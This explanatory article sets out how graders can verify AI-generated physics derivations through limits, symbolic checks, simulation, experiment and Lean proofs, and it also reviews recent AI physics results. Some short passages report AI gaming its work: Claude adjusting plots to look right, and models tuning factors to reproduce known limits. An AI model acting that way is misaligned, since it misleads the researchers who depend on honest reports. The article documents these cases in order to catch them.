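- **Factorisation** means that amplitudes split into simpler ones in special limits, as Dixon (2026) explained in a talk on AI and theoretical physics. A candidate that splits into the wrong pieces is out.

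Whether one of these conditions is evidence for a result depends on how the solver used it. *An eight loop amplitude* obtained its result mostly by translating the answer to a different problem using antipodal duality, a surprising correspondence between the two problems. It then confirmed that the amplitude had the right near-collinear, multi-Regge and factorisation limits, as well as two more special limits. A wrong translation could have failed these tests, so passing them supported both the amplitude and the duality. In a bootstrap, the solver may need the same limits to fix the coefficients, and a limit used for that cannot also serve as a test.

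The agreement between Claude's two routes rules out an error in only one of them, but not a false assumption common to both, such as an incorrect list of allowed functions. Dixon's verification is therefore important. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4gravitons, von Hippel calls the problem "particularly easy to verify" and says it had a clear recipe, worked out over many papers. He also says another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Most open problems have neither so many known limits nor a second group working on them.

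### Choosing limits that can still fail

Suppose that a solver can't calculate the decay rate and guesses its form instead:

Γ = C(μ²/M)√(1 − km²/M²)

The solver chose k = 4 to make the rate vanish at M = 2m, so a grader learns nothing by testing the rate there. The threshold condition also cannot determine the factor C.

The same reasoning applies to larger guesses. If a formula has 10 unknown coefficients and a limit supplies 14 independent equations, 10 fix the coefficients and four remain as tests. A wrong guess would probably violate at least one of the four. If the limit supplied only 10 equations, the solver could satisfy them with almost any guess that has 10 coefficients.

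With an AI solver, the imposed limit may not be visible. A model that knows the massless result can adjust a factor to reproduce it, much as Version 4 adjusts its factor to reproduce a textbook formula. The grader can guard against this in the following way:

1. List the limits and symmetries from the claim sheet before reading the derivation, and leave at least one of them out of the prompt.
2. Cross off those that the solver used to find the result or to choose between alternatives.
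3. Prefer limits in which the result is known and not zero, and make sure that they lie within the stated range of validity.
4. Apply each remaining test to deliberately damaged copies of the formula, for example with an extra factor of 2, a reversed sign or one mass in place of another.

The last step shows how much evidence a pass provides. If the formula still passes with an extra factor of 2, the test gives no evidence about factors of 2. In the decay example, this step would quickly show that the threshold test can't detect the error in Version 1.

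Graders still need to run these tests themselves, even if the solver was asked to include them. Anthropic's *Vibe physics* describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude through a particle physics calculation. Schwartz wanted the paper to include a comparison with previous results and numerical checks, but the central formula was wrong until he stepped in. Digital Watch's *Claude Opus 4.5 used in supervised theoretical physics research workflow* lists incomplete verification among the recurring problems.

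For many open problems, nobody knows a useful limit in the region of interest. The grader can still check symmetries and conservation of probability, because these follow from the assumptions on the claim sheet. The grader can also create a known case by calculating a small example directly. Guevara and colleagues had such examples for three to six gluons, but GPT-5.2 Pro had found its pattern in them, so they could not test whether the pattern continued. Had there been no proof, the obvious next test would have been the seven-gluon amplitude.

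A derivation can also fail a test because the test uses a limit from the literature that doesn't apply. The textbook zero for gluons had been standard for decades, but it relied on the hidden assumption that the momenta have no special alignment. Before rejecting a derivation for contradicting a known limit, the grader should check what that limit assumes and whether the assumption holds in this case.

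## Checking by computation, simulation and experiment

Checking limits and symmetries tests a formula under special conditions. A computer can also test it at ordinary values and check every line of algebra that leads to it, often in seconds. Simulating the physics from scratch can take months on a supercomputer. An experiment usually costs even more, and for some theories nobody knows how to do one.

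### Testing a derivation line by line

Most lines of a derivation equate two expressions. The grader can check them without a reference answer by comparing each line with the one before it, using the same symbolic and numerical tests as in answer matching.

In one step of the scalar decay, the solver rewrites the momentum √(M²/4 − m²) in terms of β. The table compares three versions of the next line at two sets of masses.

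| Momentum | M = 1, m = 0.3 | M = 1.7, m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Line before: √(M²/4 − m²) | 0.400 | 0.750 |
| Correct: Mβ/2 | 0.400 | 0.750 |
| Version 2: β/2 | 0.400 | 0.441 |
| Version 3: (M/2)√(1 − m²/M²) | 0.477 | 0.826 |

Version 2 passes at M = 1, because every power of 1 is 1. A grader should therefore use several random values rather than set masses and constants to 1, as physicists often do to shorten their formulas. For some of their problems, Chung and colleagues pass c and ħ to the grading function as separate inputs, so a missing constant changes the output.

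Version 4 fails this kind of test at any values, because the expression after the unexplained factor is introduced is four times the expression before it. Computer algebra can also find the original mistake. Differentiating the interaction −μΦφφ once with respect to Φ and twice with respect to φ gives −2μ, and multiplying by i gives the vertex factor −2iμ. The solver had −iμ.

A correct step can fail the check when the program has no range for a variable. Taking M²/4 out of the square root gives M/2 only if M is positive. SymPy does not assume this by default, so the difference between two correct lines may not simplify to zero. The grader should declare the ranges on the claim sheet, here M > 2m > 0, and choose test values within them.

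Complex numbers cause a related problem. A square root has two possible values and a logarithm infinitely many, so software picks one by a fixed rule. The chosen value jumps across a line in the complex plane called a branch cut. If the φ is massless, the loop in the optical theorem contains the term −log(−x − iε), where x is M² in some fixed unit. The tiny positive number ε specifies the side of the cut, which gives the correct imaginary part, +π. A program that drops ε and evaluates −log(−x) by the usual rule gets −π, which makes the decay rate negative.

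The grader also has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. Computers normally round numbers to about 16 significant digits. In the photon scattering formula, 1 − cos θ at θ = 10⁻⁸ radians is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but a standard program returns zero. The equivalent expression 2 sin²(θ/2) gives the right value, so two correct formulas would appear to disagree in a numerical test. Repeating the calculation with 50 digits removes a discrepancy caused by rounding, but not one caused by an error in the derivation.

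A loose tolerance has the opposite effect. At M = 1 and m = 0.05, Version 3 is 0.4% too high and a formula that ignores m is 0.5% too high, so both pass at a tolerance of 1%.

Version 1 passes all of these tests because its integral is correct and only its count of final states is wrong. A grader might then write a script that picks directions at random and adds up their contributions to the rate. If the script also omits the factor of 1/2 for identical particles, it gives 6.37 × 10⁻⁴, as Version 1 does. Running the script longer improves the agreement but doesn't correct the missing factor.

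### A symbolic checker for physics solutions

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, automated this kind of checking for the problems in TPBench. A language model divides a solution into numbered steps, writes a SymPy script for each calculation, runs it and compares the output with the result in the solution. If a script crashes, the model rewrites it. The model then gives the whole solution a score of 0 or 1, and the system repeats the process and averages the scores. Solutions averaged 8.2 verification steps, and 83% of the steps involved a script.

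The goal was to choose the best of 50 attempts at each problem. The table shows how often different methods chose a correct answer when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, both produced and checked the answers.

| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model's opinion, no scripts | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
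| SymPy checker | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Perfect choice | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On the research-level problems (level 5), the checker solved six and majority voting solved four, a lead of 18 percentage points but only two problems. On level 4 the checker solved one fewer, so its overall lead was 16 to 15. With the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved eight level 4 problems to majority voting's five. The results most clearly show that scripts helped more than asking the same model for its opinion.

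The checker also passed wrong solutions. Gao and colleagues report that several solutions to the same problem often received perfect scores despite having different answers, and that 31% of the problems needed a tie-break. At most one of the different answers can be right, so every tie between perfect scores includes at least one false pass.

One worked example concerns dark-matter haloes, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. A simulation sets the density of haloes proportional to 1 + bδ, where δ is a random fluctuation with standard deviation σ, and replaces negative densities with zero. The task is to find the effective value of b after this clipping. The solver calculated an average of δ over the unclipped region and wrote σ² instead of σ. A check with SymPy revealed the extra factor of σ and a similar mistake in the next average.

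Dimensional analysis would not have found these errors, since σ is a pure number, and neither would a test at σ = 1. Checking the limit of very small fluctuations would have exposed the errors. Clipping almost never happens in that limit, so the effective value should approach b, but the solver's formula approaches bσ. This mismatch shows that the formula is wrong. The scripts also show where the derivation went wrong.

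A grader should read the scripts as well as the verdicts. In the last step of the halo example, the solution contains the complementary error function, erfc, but the script uses the error function, erf, and the checker marked the step as correct. Unless this is a misprint, the script tested a different formula from the one in the solution.

A more worrying example concerns particle production in an expanding universe. The size of the universe follows one formula at negative times and another at positive times. The solver used the negative-time formula to find where a certain frequency vanishes, although the resulting complex time has a positive real part. The checker confirmed the algebra but did not flag the choice of formula. Its "script" for this step contained only comments and no code. The checker later rejected the solution because it lacked a factor of a_e, the size of the universe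 at the changeover. Under the common convention a_e = 1, the missing factor would have made no difference, removing this reason for rejection.

Gao and colleagues say that their checker can handle ordinary algebra, calculus and residues, but only some approximations and limits. It cannot reliably check general tensor calculations or path integrals, because SymPy has no general tools for them. It sometimes rejected correct advanced steps because it could not verify them.

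### Checking types, values and units

Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, restrict what a solver can write, so that a program can check steps without having to interpret prose. The solver builds each step from a library of 128 calculations and 15 logical operations. A program then tests whether:

- the inputs and outputs have the right types;
- the stated value agrees with a fresh calculation to within one part in 100,000;
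- the units are right.

Suppose a problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, which is 9 joules. A solver calculates the momentum instead and gets 6 kg·m/s. This step doesn't answer the question, but it passes every test because the types, value and units are all correct for a momentum.

Zi and colleagues therefore trained a language model to judge whether a step suits the problem. They took 140,000 correct steps and made a wrong partner for each by swapping the formula or one of the variables. A program then recalculated the numbers so that the wrong steps would also pass the symbolic tests. The model had to learn from the context which step in each pair was right.

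ProcessBench is a set of mathematics solutions in which the grader has to locate the first error or recognise that there is none. Its score, F1, is high only if a grader does well on both flawed and correct solutions. The trained model scored 68.8 alone and 74.2 with the symbolic tests. The best competing model of its size scored 73.5, so the tests added 5.4 points but left the model only 0.7 points ahead. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model with the tests recognised 82.5% of the correct solutions as correct but located the first error in only 56.8% of the flawed ones.

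Zi and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary Python on 100 longer problems. The Python program ran without an error message but carried out faulty reasoning in 21% of cases, compared with 5% for the restricted steps. However, the restriction limits what the method can check. The checker abstained on 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus and 38.5% in geometry.

Its physics library covers topics such as Ohm's law, friction and radioactive decay. A derivation in quantum field theory would mostly fall outside it.

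### What computation leaves unchecked

In 2025, Chung and colleagues encouraged models to check their own work with Python and found that this barely improved the results. More recent models gain more from such tools. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 43 problems based on research papers and changed a condition in each, so that the published derivation might no longer apply. Five models attempted the problems twice, once without tools and once with access to Python or similar tools. The table shows the number of errors in the 209 pairs of answers.

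| Main error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, such as a wrong sign | 123 | 67 |
| Concept, such as a formula that doesn't apply | 70 | 75 |
| Missing result or argument | 74 | 50 |
| Unproved inference | 28 | 16 |
| **Total** | **295** | **208** |

Calculation errors fell by 46%, while conceptual errors stayed at about the same level. For Qwen3.7-Max, an Alibaba model, calculation errors fell from 50 to 16, but conceptual errors fell only from 26 to 24. Besides having tools, most of the models also had more room to reason and could work over many turns, so some of the improvement may come from the extra effort. That effort did not noticeably reduce conceptual errors either.

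Zhang and colleagues give a typical conceptual error from string theory. A model correctly calculated the frequencies of a vibrating string, √(n² + m²), and then used them directly as energies. These frequencies are defined with respect to an internal time τ, but the problem defined energy with respect to another time, x⁺ = α′p⁺τ, so the frequencies must be divided by α′p⁺. Computer algebra would confirm the square root but would not detect that the model had used the wrong time variable. In units where α′p⁺ = 1, the final numbers would also be correct.

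Computation can still refute a general claim by producing a counterexample. In another problem, a model found that three polynomials shared roots in pairs and concluded that all three had a common root. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the first polynomial has roots 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the second has roots 1 and 1/4, and the third has roots 1/2 and 1/4. Each pair shares a root, but no root is common to all three.

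Models don't always use tools well. The answers from models with tools still contained 67 calculation errors. In one case, DeepSeek v4 Pro left out a term in a Taylor expansion, and the omission spread to several later results. A grader should therefore run the algebra tests even if the solver had access to the same software.

### Simulation as another route to the result

A simulation can test an approximation by solving the original equations without it. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), relies on replacing sin θ with θ, which is accurate only for small swings. A simulation that keeps sin θ gives a period 0.2% longer than the formula's if the pendulum swings out to 10 degrees, 7.3% longer at 60 degrees and 18% longer at 90.

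For the scalar decay, a simulation can start from the Lagrangian and count the final states directly. Physicists often model the particles in a box with periodic boundaries, which allows only certain momenta. The six smallest non-zero momenta point along the positive and negative x, y and z directions. The two φ must have opposite momenta, so these six form three pairs. A program that loops over the momentum of "the first φ" counts six states and reproduces Version 1. If it instead records how many particles have each momentum, it counts three states, which gives the factor of 1/2 without anyone inserting it.

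Simulating the full theory would be much harder. The program would need an extra term in the potential energy, such as λφ⁴, to keep the energy bounded below. With μ = 0.1 and M = 1, λ must exceed μ²/(2M²) = 0.005. Such a small term changes the decay rate only at order μ⁴, beyond the accuracy of the derivation. The number of possible states also grows so fast that the program has to discard most of them. Every simulation makes approximations, and it is most useful when they differ from those in the derivation.

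The grader then has to test whether the numerical result depends on the step size. Suppose a program follows a large number of decaying particles and removes a fixed share of those remaining at each step. The table shows the computed fraction remaining after one lifetime.

| Steps per lifetime | Fraction remaining | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3487 | |
| 20 | 0.3585 | 0.0098 |
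| 40 | 0.3632 | 0.0047 |
| 80 | 0.3656 | 0.0023 |

Each time the number of steps doubles, the change roughly halves. If this continues, the remaining changes add up to about 0.0023, which gives a final value of 0.3679. This matches the exact answer, e⁻¹, to four decimal places. The grader could make the same estimate without knowing the exact answer.

Convergence shows that a program is solving its equations accurately, but the equations may be wrong. A program with the wrong decay rate would converge just as well. If the rate is double the correct value, as in Version 1, the fraction settles at e⁻², or 0.135.

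Smaller steps can require much more computation. In a simulation of three-dimensional space, halving both the grid spacing and the time step multiplies the work by about 16. Jesse Thaler, a physicist at MIT, says in Physics Today's *physics ai and the future of discovery* that 10% of all open supercomputing resources in the US go to lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time.

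### Testing a program without knowing its output

Before trusting a simulation, the grader should run it on problems with known solutions. A pendulum program should give the textbook period for small swings, and a decay program should find no decays when μ is zero. The known solutions also have to be right. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in TheoPhysEval, now has GPT-6 Astra check one of his old papers for errors every day. He told Kagan-Kans that the model "has something to say" about nearly every one.

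Known solutions may also be too simple to test the part of the program that matters. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct. Scientific software often has none, because people write it to calculate things they don't yet know.

Metamorphic testing checks a program without a reference answer by comparing its outputs for related inputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that the program gives the same value for the sine of π − 1.234. The symmetry test that reverses the sign of μ works in the same way, as does checking that halving μ at weak coupling reduces the decay rate to a quarter. Neither of these two tests can detect a decay rate that is wrong by an overall factor of 2.

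A better choice of related inputs can expose even the missing factor in Version 1. Suppose that there are two light fields, φ₁ and φ₂, with the same mass. Physicists can combine them into one complex field χ, which describes a particle and its antiparticle. The same interaction can then be written in two ways:

−gΦχ\*χ = −(g/2)Φφ₁² − (g/2)Φφ₂²

On the left, the Φ decays into a particle and an antiparticle, which are distinguishable. On the right, it decays into two identical φ₁ or two identical φ₂. Since the theory is the same, the total rate must be the same too. The table gives the results for g = 0.2, M = 1 and m = 0.3.

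| Method | One complex field | Two real fields |
|---|---|---|
| With the 1/2 for identical particles | 6.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.37 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Without it, as in Version 1 | 6.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Version 1's method contradicts itself, so the grader can tell it has a mistake without knowing the correct rate or even which of the two results is wrong. But the grader needs to know enough physics to think of rewriting the theory, and on an open problem it may be hard to find a transformation that affects the doubtful step.

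The grader should also run the final comparisons personally. In Matthew Schwartz's project, Claude adjusted plots to make them look right, so a plot supplied by the solver is weak evidence.

### What an experiment can decide

A derivation can be correct even if the theory it starts from doesn't describe nature. An experiment tests the two together, so a disagreement may come from the derivation, the theory or the experiment itself.

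If the Φ existed and physicists could time N of its decays, they could measure its mean lifetime with a relative statistical uncertainty of about 1/√N. With 100 decays the uncertainty would be 10%, which is enough to tell the correct lifetime from Version 1's, which is half as long. Version 3's is 16% too short, and distinguishing it clearly would take about 1,000 decays, which would reduce the uncertainty to 3%. More decays would not correct a systematic error, such as a clock that runs slow.

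If the Φ had a mass of 1 GeV, nobody could time its decays, because light travels less than a trillionth of a metre in its lifetime of 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds. Physicists would instead measure the spread in the particle's mass, which is larger for shorter lifetimes. For the correct rate, the spread is about 0.3 MeV, or 0.03% of the mass, so the detector would need very fine resolution.

The comparison also requires an independent value of μ. If physicists had to determine μ from this decay, Version 1 would fit the data perfectly with μ = 0.071 instead of 0.1, because the smaller coupling would compensate for the factor of 2. To detect the discrepancy, they would need another measurement that depends on μ, such as how often two φ particles scatter off each other. As with limiting cases, a measurement that the solver used to fix a constant cannot also test the formula.

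Experiments can't test some theoretical results, such as the single-minus gluon amplitudes and the nine-loop calculation. This doesn't weaken the derivations, because the results are about the mathematics of a stated theory, and proofs and independent calculations can settle them.

Quantum gravity is a harder case because its theories are supposed to describe nature. Physicists expect its effects to become strong at around 10¹⁹ GeV, about 10¹⁵ times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. A simple estimate of their size at the collider's energy is around one part in 10³⁰. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, says observing them would need machines far beyond current technology. It warns that AI can produce theories that are consistent but impossible to test.

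According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a researcher claims to have worked out a new approach to quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra, but neither an experiment nor a computer can verify it. A grader could still check the algebra, whether probabilities add up to 1, and whether the theory reduces to Einstein's theory of gravity at low energies. But competing theories could pass all these tests, and at most one can be a complete description of nature unless they turn out to be the same theory in different forms.

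## Checking with a theorem prover

Numerical tests check a claim only at the values someone tries, whereas a mathematical proof covers every value the claim applies to. A theorem prover, or proof assistant, is software that checks a proof step by step. Someone must first formalise the derivation, which means rewriting the claim and its proof in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proofs in Lean.

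### What acceptance guarantees

In Lean, the step of the scalar decay that expresses the momentum in terms of β looks like this:

```
noncomputable def beta (M m : ℝ) : ℝ := √(1 - 4 * m^2 / M^2)

theorem momentum_eq (M m : ℝ) (h1 : 0 < m) (h2 : 2 * m < M) :
    √(M^2 / 4 - m^2) = M * beta M m / 2 := by ...
```

The first line defines β. The theorem states that √(M²/4 − m²) equals Mβ/2 for all real numbers M and m with m > 0 and M > 2m, and the proof replaces the dots. A person or an AI model can write the proof by any method, because a small program called the kernel checks every step. Douglas (2026) notes in *Axioms for physical reasoning* that the kernel has only a few thousand lines. If the right-hand side were Version 3's (M/2)√(1 − m²/M²), the statement would be false and the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

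If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from its hypotheses, the definitions and a set of axioms. These axioms include a few rules of logic and any others the author has declared. The author can also fill a gap with the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals such gaps. It doesn't list the theorem's own hypotheses, such as M > 2m, so the grader has to read those.

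The guarantee fails if the kernel has a bug, and Lean has had one, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written by a mathematician. The guarantee is also worthless if the hypotheses contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. The grader can rule this out for the hypotheses above by finding one example that satisfies them all, such as M = 1 and m = 0.3.

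A more likely problem is a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake.

A formal statement that misstates the physics is harder to notice if it happens to be true. Lean's mathematics library defines 1/0 as 0. At M = 2m the decay rate Γ is zero, so the Φ has an infinite lifetime, but defining the lifetime as 1/Γ in Lean makes it zero. Lean could therefore accept a proof of a theorem that gives the wrong lifetime at M = 2m.

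The kernel also can't check whether the assumptions describe nature. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, checked in Lean, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian magazine describes it as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until the equations break down, with a small part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. No real fluid can do this, because fluids consist of molecules and the equations don't apply at molecular scales.

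### Formalising the scalar decay

The kinematics and the final integral are easy to formalise because they are ordinary mathematics. The rule that turns a Lagrangian into a decay rate is harder, and there are three places to start:

1. **The finished rule.** The author defines the rate as |𝓜|²pΩ/(32π²M²) and chooses Ω, the solid angle that contains each final state once.
2. **The final states.** The author defines a state by how many particles have each momentum, and the rate as a sum over states. The 1/2 for identical particles then follows from the counting, as it did for particles in a box.
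3. **The Lagrangian.** The author constructs the interacting quantum theory and proves that the Φ decays at the claimed rate.

The third is far beyond what anyone has formalised for this theory. *Formalization of QFT* constructs a free scalar field in four dimensions, which corresponds to the parts of the Lagrangian without the interaction, and nothing can decay without an interaction.

With the first starting point, the proof is one line of algebra, and which formula it proves depends on Ω. The table shows which formulas Lean could certify for all M > 2m with the right Ω and with the wrong one.

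| Claimed rate | Ω = 2π (right) | Ω = 4π (omits the 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | Provable | False |
| Version 1 | False | Provable |
| Version 2 | False | False |
| Version 3 | False | False |
| Version 4 | Formula provable, but not by the solver's steps | False |

With the wrong definition, Lean certifies Version 1 and rejects the correct derivation. Version 1 and the definition share the same error, which is most likely to happen when the same model writes both.

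A grader can test a definition by trying to prove a statement that must hold if the definition is correct. For example, rewriting two real fields as one complex field cannot change the total decay rate. Comparing the two rates numerically revealed the missing 1/2, but their equality can also be stated as a theorem. The theorem is false if the definition uses Ω = 4π for every pair of products.

### Physics libraries and benchmarks

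Formalising is much easier if somebody has already written the definitions. According to Douglas, Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, contains several hundred thousand theorems. Work on formalising physics in Lean started much later. Joseph Tooby-Smith, now at the University of Bath, introduced a library for particle physics in *HepLean* (2024). His *Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4* (2024) added the index notation that physicists use for tensors. The project became PhysLean, and then Physlib after merging with a library for quantum information.

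*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes Physlib as now the largest physics library in Lean. Physlib's contributors choose a convenient starting point, as physicists do in papers, rather than trying to derive all of physics from a few axioms. Someone may later derive that starting point from something more basic.

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a confusingly similar library, PhysLib, measured how well AI models could prove physics statements. It formalised 200 problems from university textbooks and competitions, half of them in mechanics. Each model had 16 attempts per problem, with and without the library in its prompt.

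| Model | Proved without library | Proved with library |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, now long out of date, proved none of the 34 hardest problems. AI systems have since produced far longer proofs. Xena describes compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

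For open problems, how the statements were written matters more than the scores. Lean can't be asked to find an answer, so Li and colleagues rewrote each question as "prove that the answer is …". They had a language model solve the problem and used the physical laws from its solution as hypotheses. If the model chose a wrong law, it would have become an assumption, and only the human reviewers, at least two per problem, could have caught it.

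One of their competition problems concerns a mass moving in a circle with friction. Its hypotheses include the horizontal and vertical force balances, as well as formulas for the friction and the normal force. The formulas follow from the balances, so including them as hypotheses gives the prover part of the solution.

### An error in a standard reference

The Standard Model of particle physics contains one Higgs doublet, a pair of complex fields. A popular extension has two doublets. For such a theory to be stable, its potential energy must have a lower bound. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a criterion for this, and their paper became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith tried to add the criterion to Physlib as a routine exercise and found that it was wrong.

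The potential has the form

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k)

Here K > 0 measures the overall size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how the two doublets are related. According to the 2006 paper, the potential is stable exactly when every k has either J₄ > 0, or J₄ = 0 and J₂ ≥ 0. This condition ensures that V has a lowest value along each fixed direction k.

Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ vanishes only at k₁ = 1, where the limit on the length forces k₂ to be 0 as well, so the criterion holds. But if k₂ is negative, the lowest value of V along that direction is −k₂²/(4(1 − k₁)²). Setting k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t gives the following values:

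| t (radians) | Lowest V in this direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | −99.8 |
| 0.01 | about −10,000 |

The potential has a minimum along every direction, but these minima decrease without limit as t approaches zero. A numerical check along randomly chosen directions would find a finite minimum each time and could easily suggest, wrongly, that the potential was stable.

Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential meets the criterion but has no lower bound, which shows that the criterion is wrong. A failed attempt to prove the criterion would not have shown this, because a valid proof might still have existed. Tooby-Smith also proved a corrected criterion. The error probably has little practical effect, because it affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many papers use only the quartic part of the potential, for which the old conclusions hold.

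Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper found through formalisation, and did the work without extensive use of AI. The paper was one of the first at that level that anyone tried to formalise, and was chosen because it seemed likely to be correct. Finding an error in it is concerning, though one case can't provide an error rate for the literature.

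### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, describes electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists calculate with it using approximations and simulations, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory exists, meaning that some mathematical object satisfies a suitable set of axioms. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced such a proof, along with results in other fields, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and described the manuscripts as "raw research data". It gave the material to a group of five physicists chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross to check before publication.

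A computer could check the proof, so the committee concentrated on what the proof established. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the first release followed a week later, with a part still missing.

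On 25 November Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the construction passed. A valid Lean proof was therefore not enough to establish the announced result, and specialists were needed to notice the gap. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. It released the rest of the material marked as unassessed.

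Physicists' everyday calculations don't depend on the proof. In 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), von Hippel explains that the usual approximations and simulations are well tested, and that an exact definition would matter mainly in controversial corner cases. Existence is only the first step of the Millennium Prize Problem on Yang–Mills theory, which also requires proving that there is a mass gap, meaning that creating even the lightest particle takes a minimum amount of energy.

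Theorems with similar names can prove very different things. *lgt*, a Lean library, contains a complete proof of a mass gap for Yang–Mills theory on a grid at strong coupling. Continuous spacetime corresponds to weak coupling, so this leaves the prize problem open. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a July 2025 post on a Lean forum, announced an "axiom and sorry-free" proof of both existence and the mass gap, based on the poster's own framework, Recognition Science. Its theorem is that something satisfying a condition called `is_pure_su3_ym` exists, so the theorem's value depends on how the code defines that condition. The mass gap was still an open problem in November 2026.

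A grader should check what is meant by "formal proof." OpenAI used the phrase for its internal model's proof of the gluon formula. The announcement didn't say which language the proof was in, so Huschenbeth (2026) asked other Lean users in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*. Without code to run, a grader should treat such a proof like any other written argument.

### Making unproved assumptions explicit

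Most results in theoretical physics are not theorems. Physicists trust them because several lines of reasoning agree with one another and with experiment. Douglas argues that Lean can still help by separating an argument's assumptions from the conclusions derived from them. Douglas thinks the typical mistake in an AI derivation is an invented assumption presented as if it were derived, since software can catch wrong algebra automatically.

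Douglas tried this on Seiberg–Witten theory, whose solution physicists universally accept but can't prove from first principles. The Lean version states the physics as eight named groups of hypotheses. One requires a quantity to be positive, so that no state has a negative probability. Another is that the solution becomes singular only where a charged particle becomes massless. Lean then checks that the solution follows from these hypotheses and some classical mathematics, part of which Douglas also assumes without formal proof.

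The hypotheses still need support from outside Lean, for which Douglas relied on external review and a separate numerical calculation. But writing them formally showed that a condition on the small corrections at weak coupling excluded nothing unless it also fixed how their coefficients scale.

This is close to a claim sheet that a computer can enforce. In Version 4 of the decay, the proof would either fail at the unexplained factor of 4 or have to state it as a hypothesis, where the grader would see it.

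### When formalisation is worth the effort

In 2025 Li and colleagues described the foundations for formal physics as absent or fragmented, and this is still largely true for most research topics. A grader checking a new calculation in quantum field theory would first have to write many of the formal definitions. However, Tooby-Smith argues that formal verification should become the gold standard for physics papers, and *Formalization of QFT* presents its formalization of the free field as evidence that existing AI tools can formalize long arguments.

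AI has made proofs easier to produce, but somebody still has to check what they prove. The Xena blog discusses an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 results, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, calls the accumulation of unreviewed definitions "semantic debt", because later work builds on them while the code continues to compile.

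Formalisation therefore saves a grader work only if the statement and its definitions are easier to check than the derivation. For the decay, starting from the finished rule saves no work, because the only doubtful step, the choice of Ω, is part of the definition. Starting from the final states can save work, because a physicist can check a definition of identical particles without thinking about decay rates.

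Approximate arguments are harder to formalise because an approximation is not an equation. For example, the period of a real pendulum swing never exactly equals 2π√(L/g). An author can replace sin θ with θ in the equation of motion, which makes the approximation an assumption, or do the extra work of proving that the period approaches 2π√(L/g) as the swing shrinks. To justify using the formula for a 10-degree swing, the author also needs a bound on the error.

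Perturbation theory, which expands a result in powers of a small coupling, adds another difficulty. The decay rate μ²β/(8πM) is the first term of this expansion. Proving that it approximates the true rate requires defining the true rate, which in turn requires the full interacting theory. That theory may not exist. For the simplest scalar theory with a φ⁴ term in four dimensions, mathematicians have proved that the interactions disappear as the grid spacing goes to zero. An author can avoid the problem by using the rules for diagrams to define the first term and proving only the algebra that follows. The link between those rules and the full theory then remains an assumption, as it does in the textbooks.

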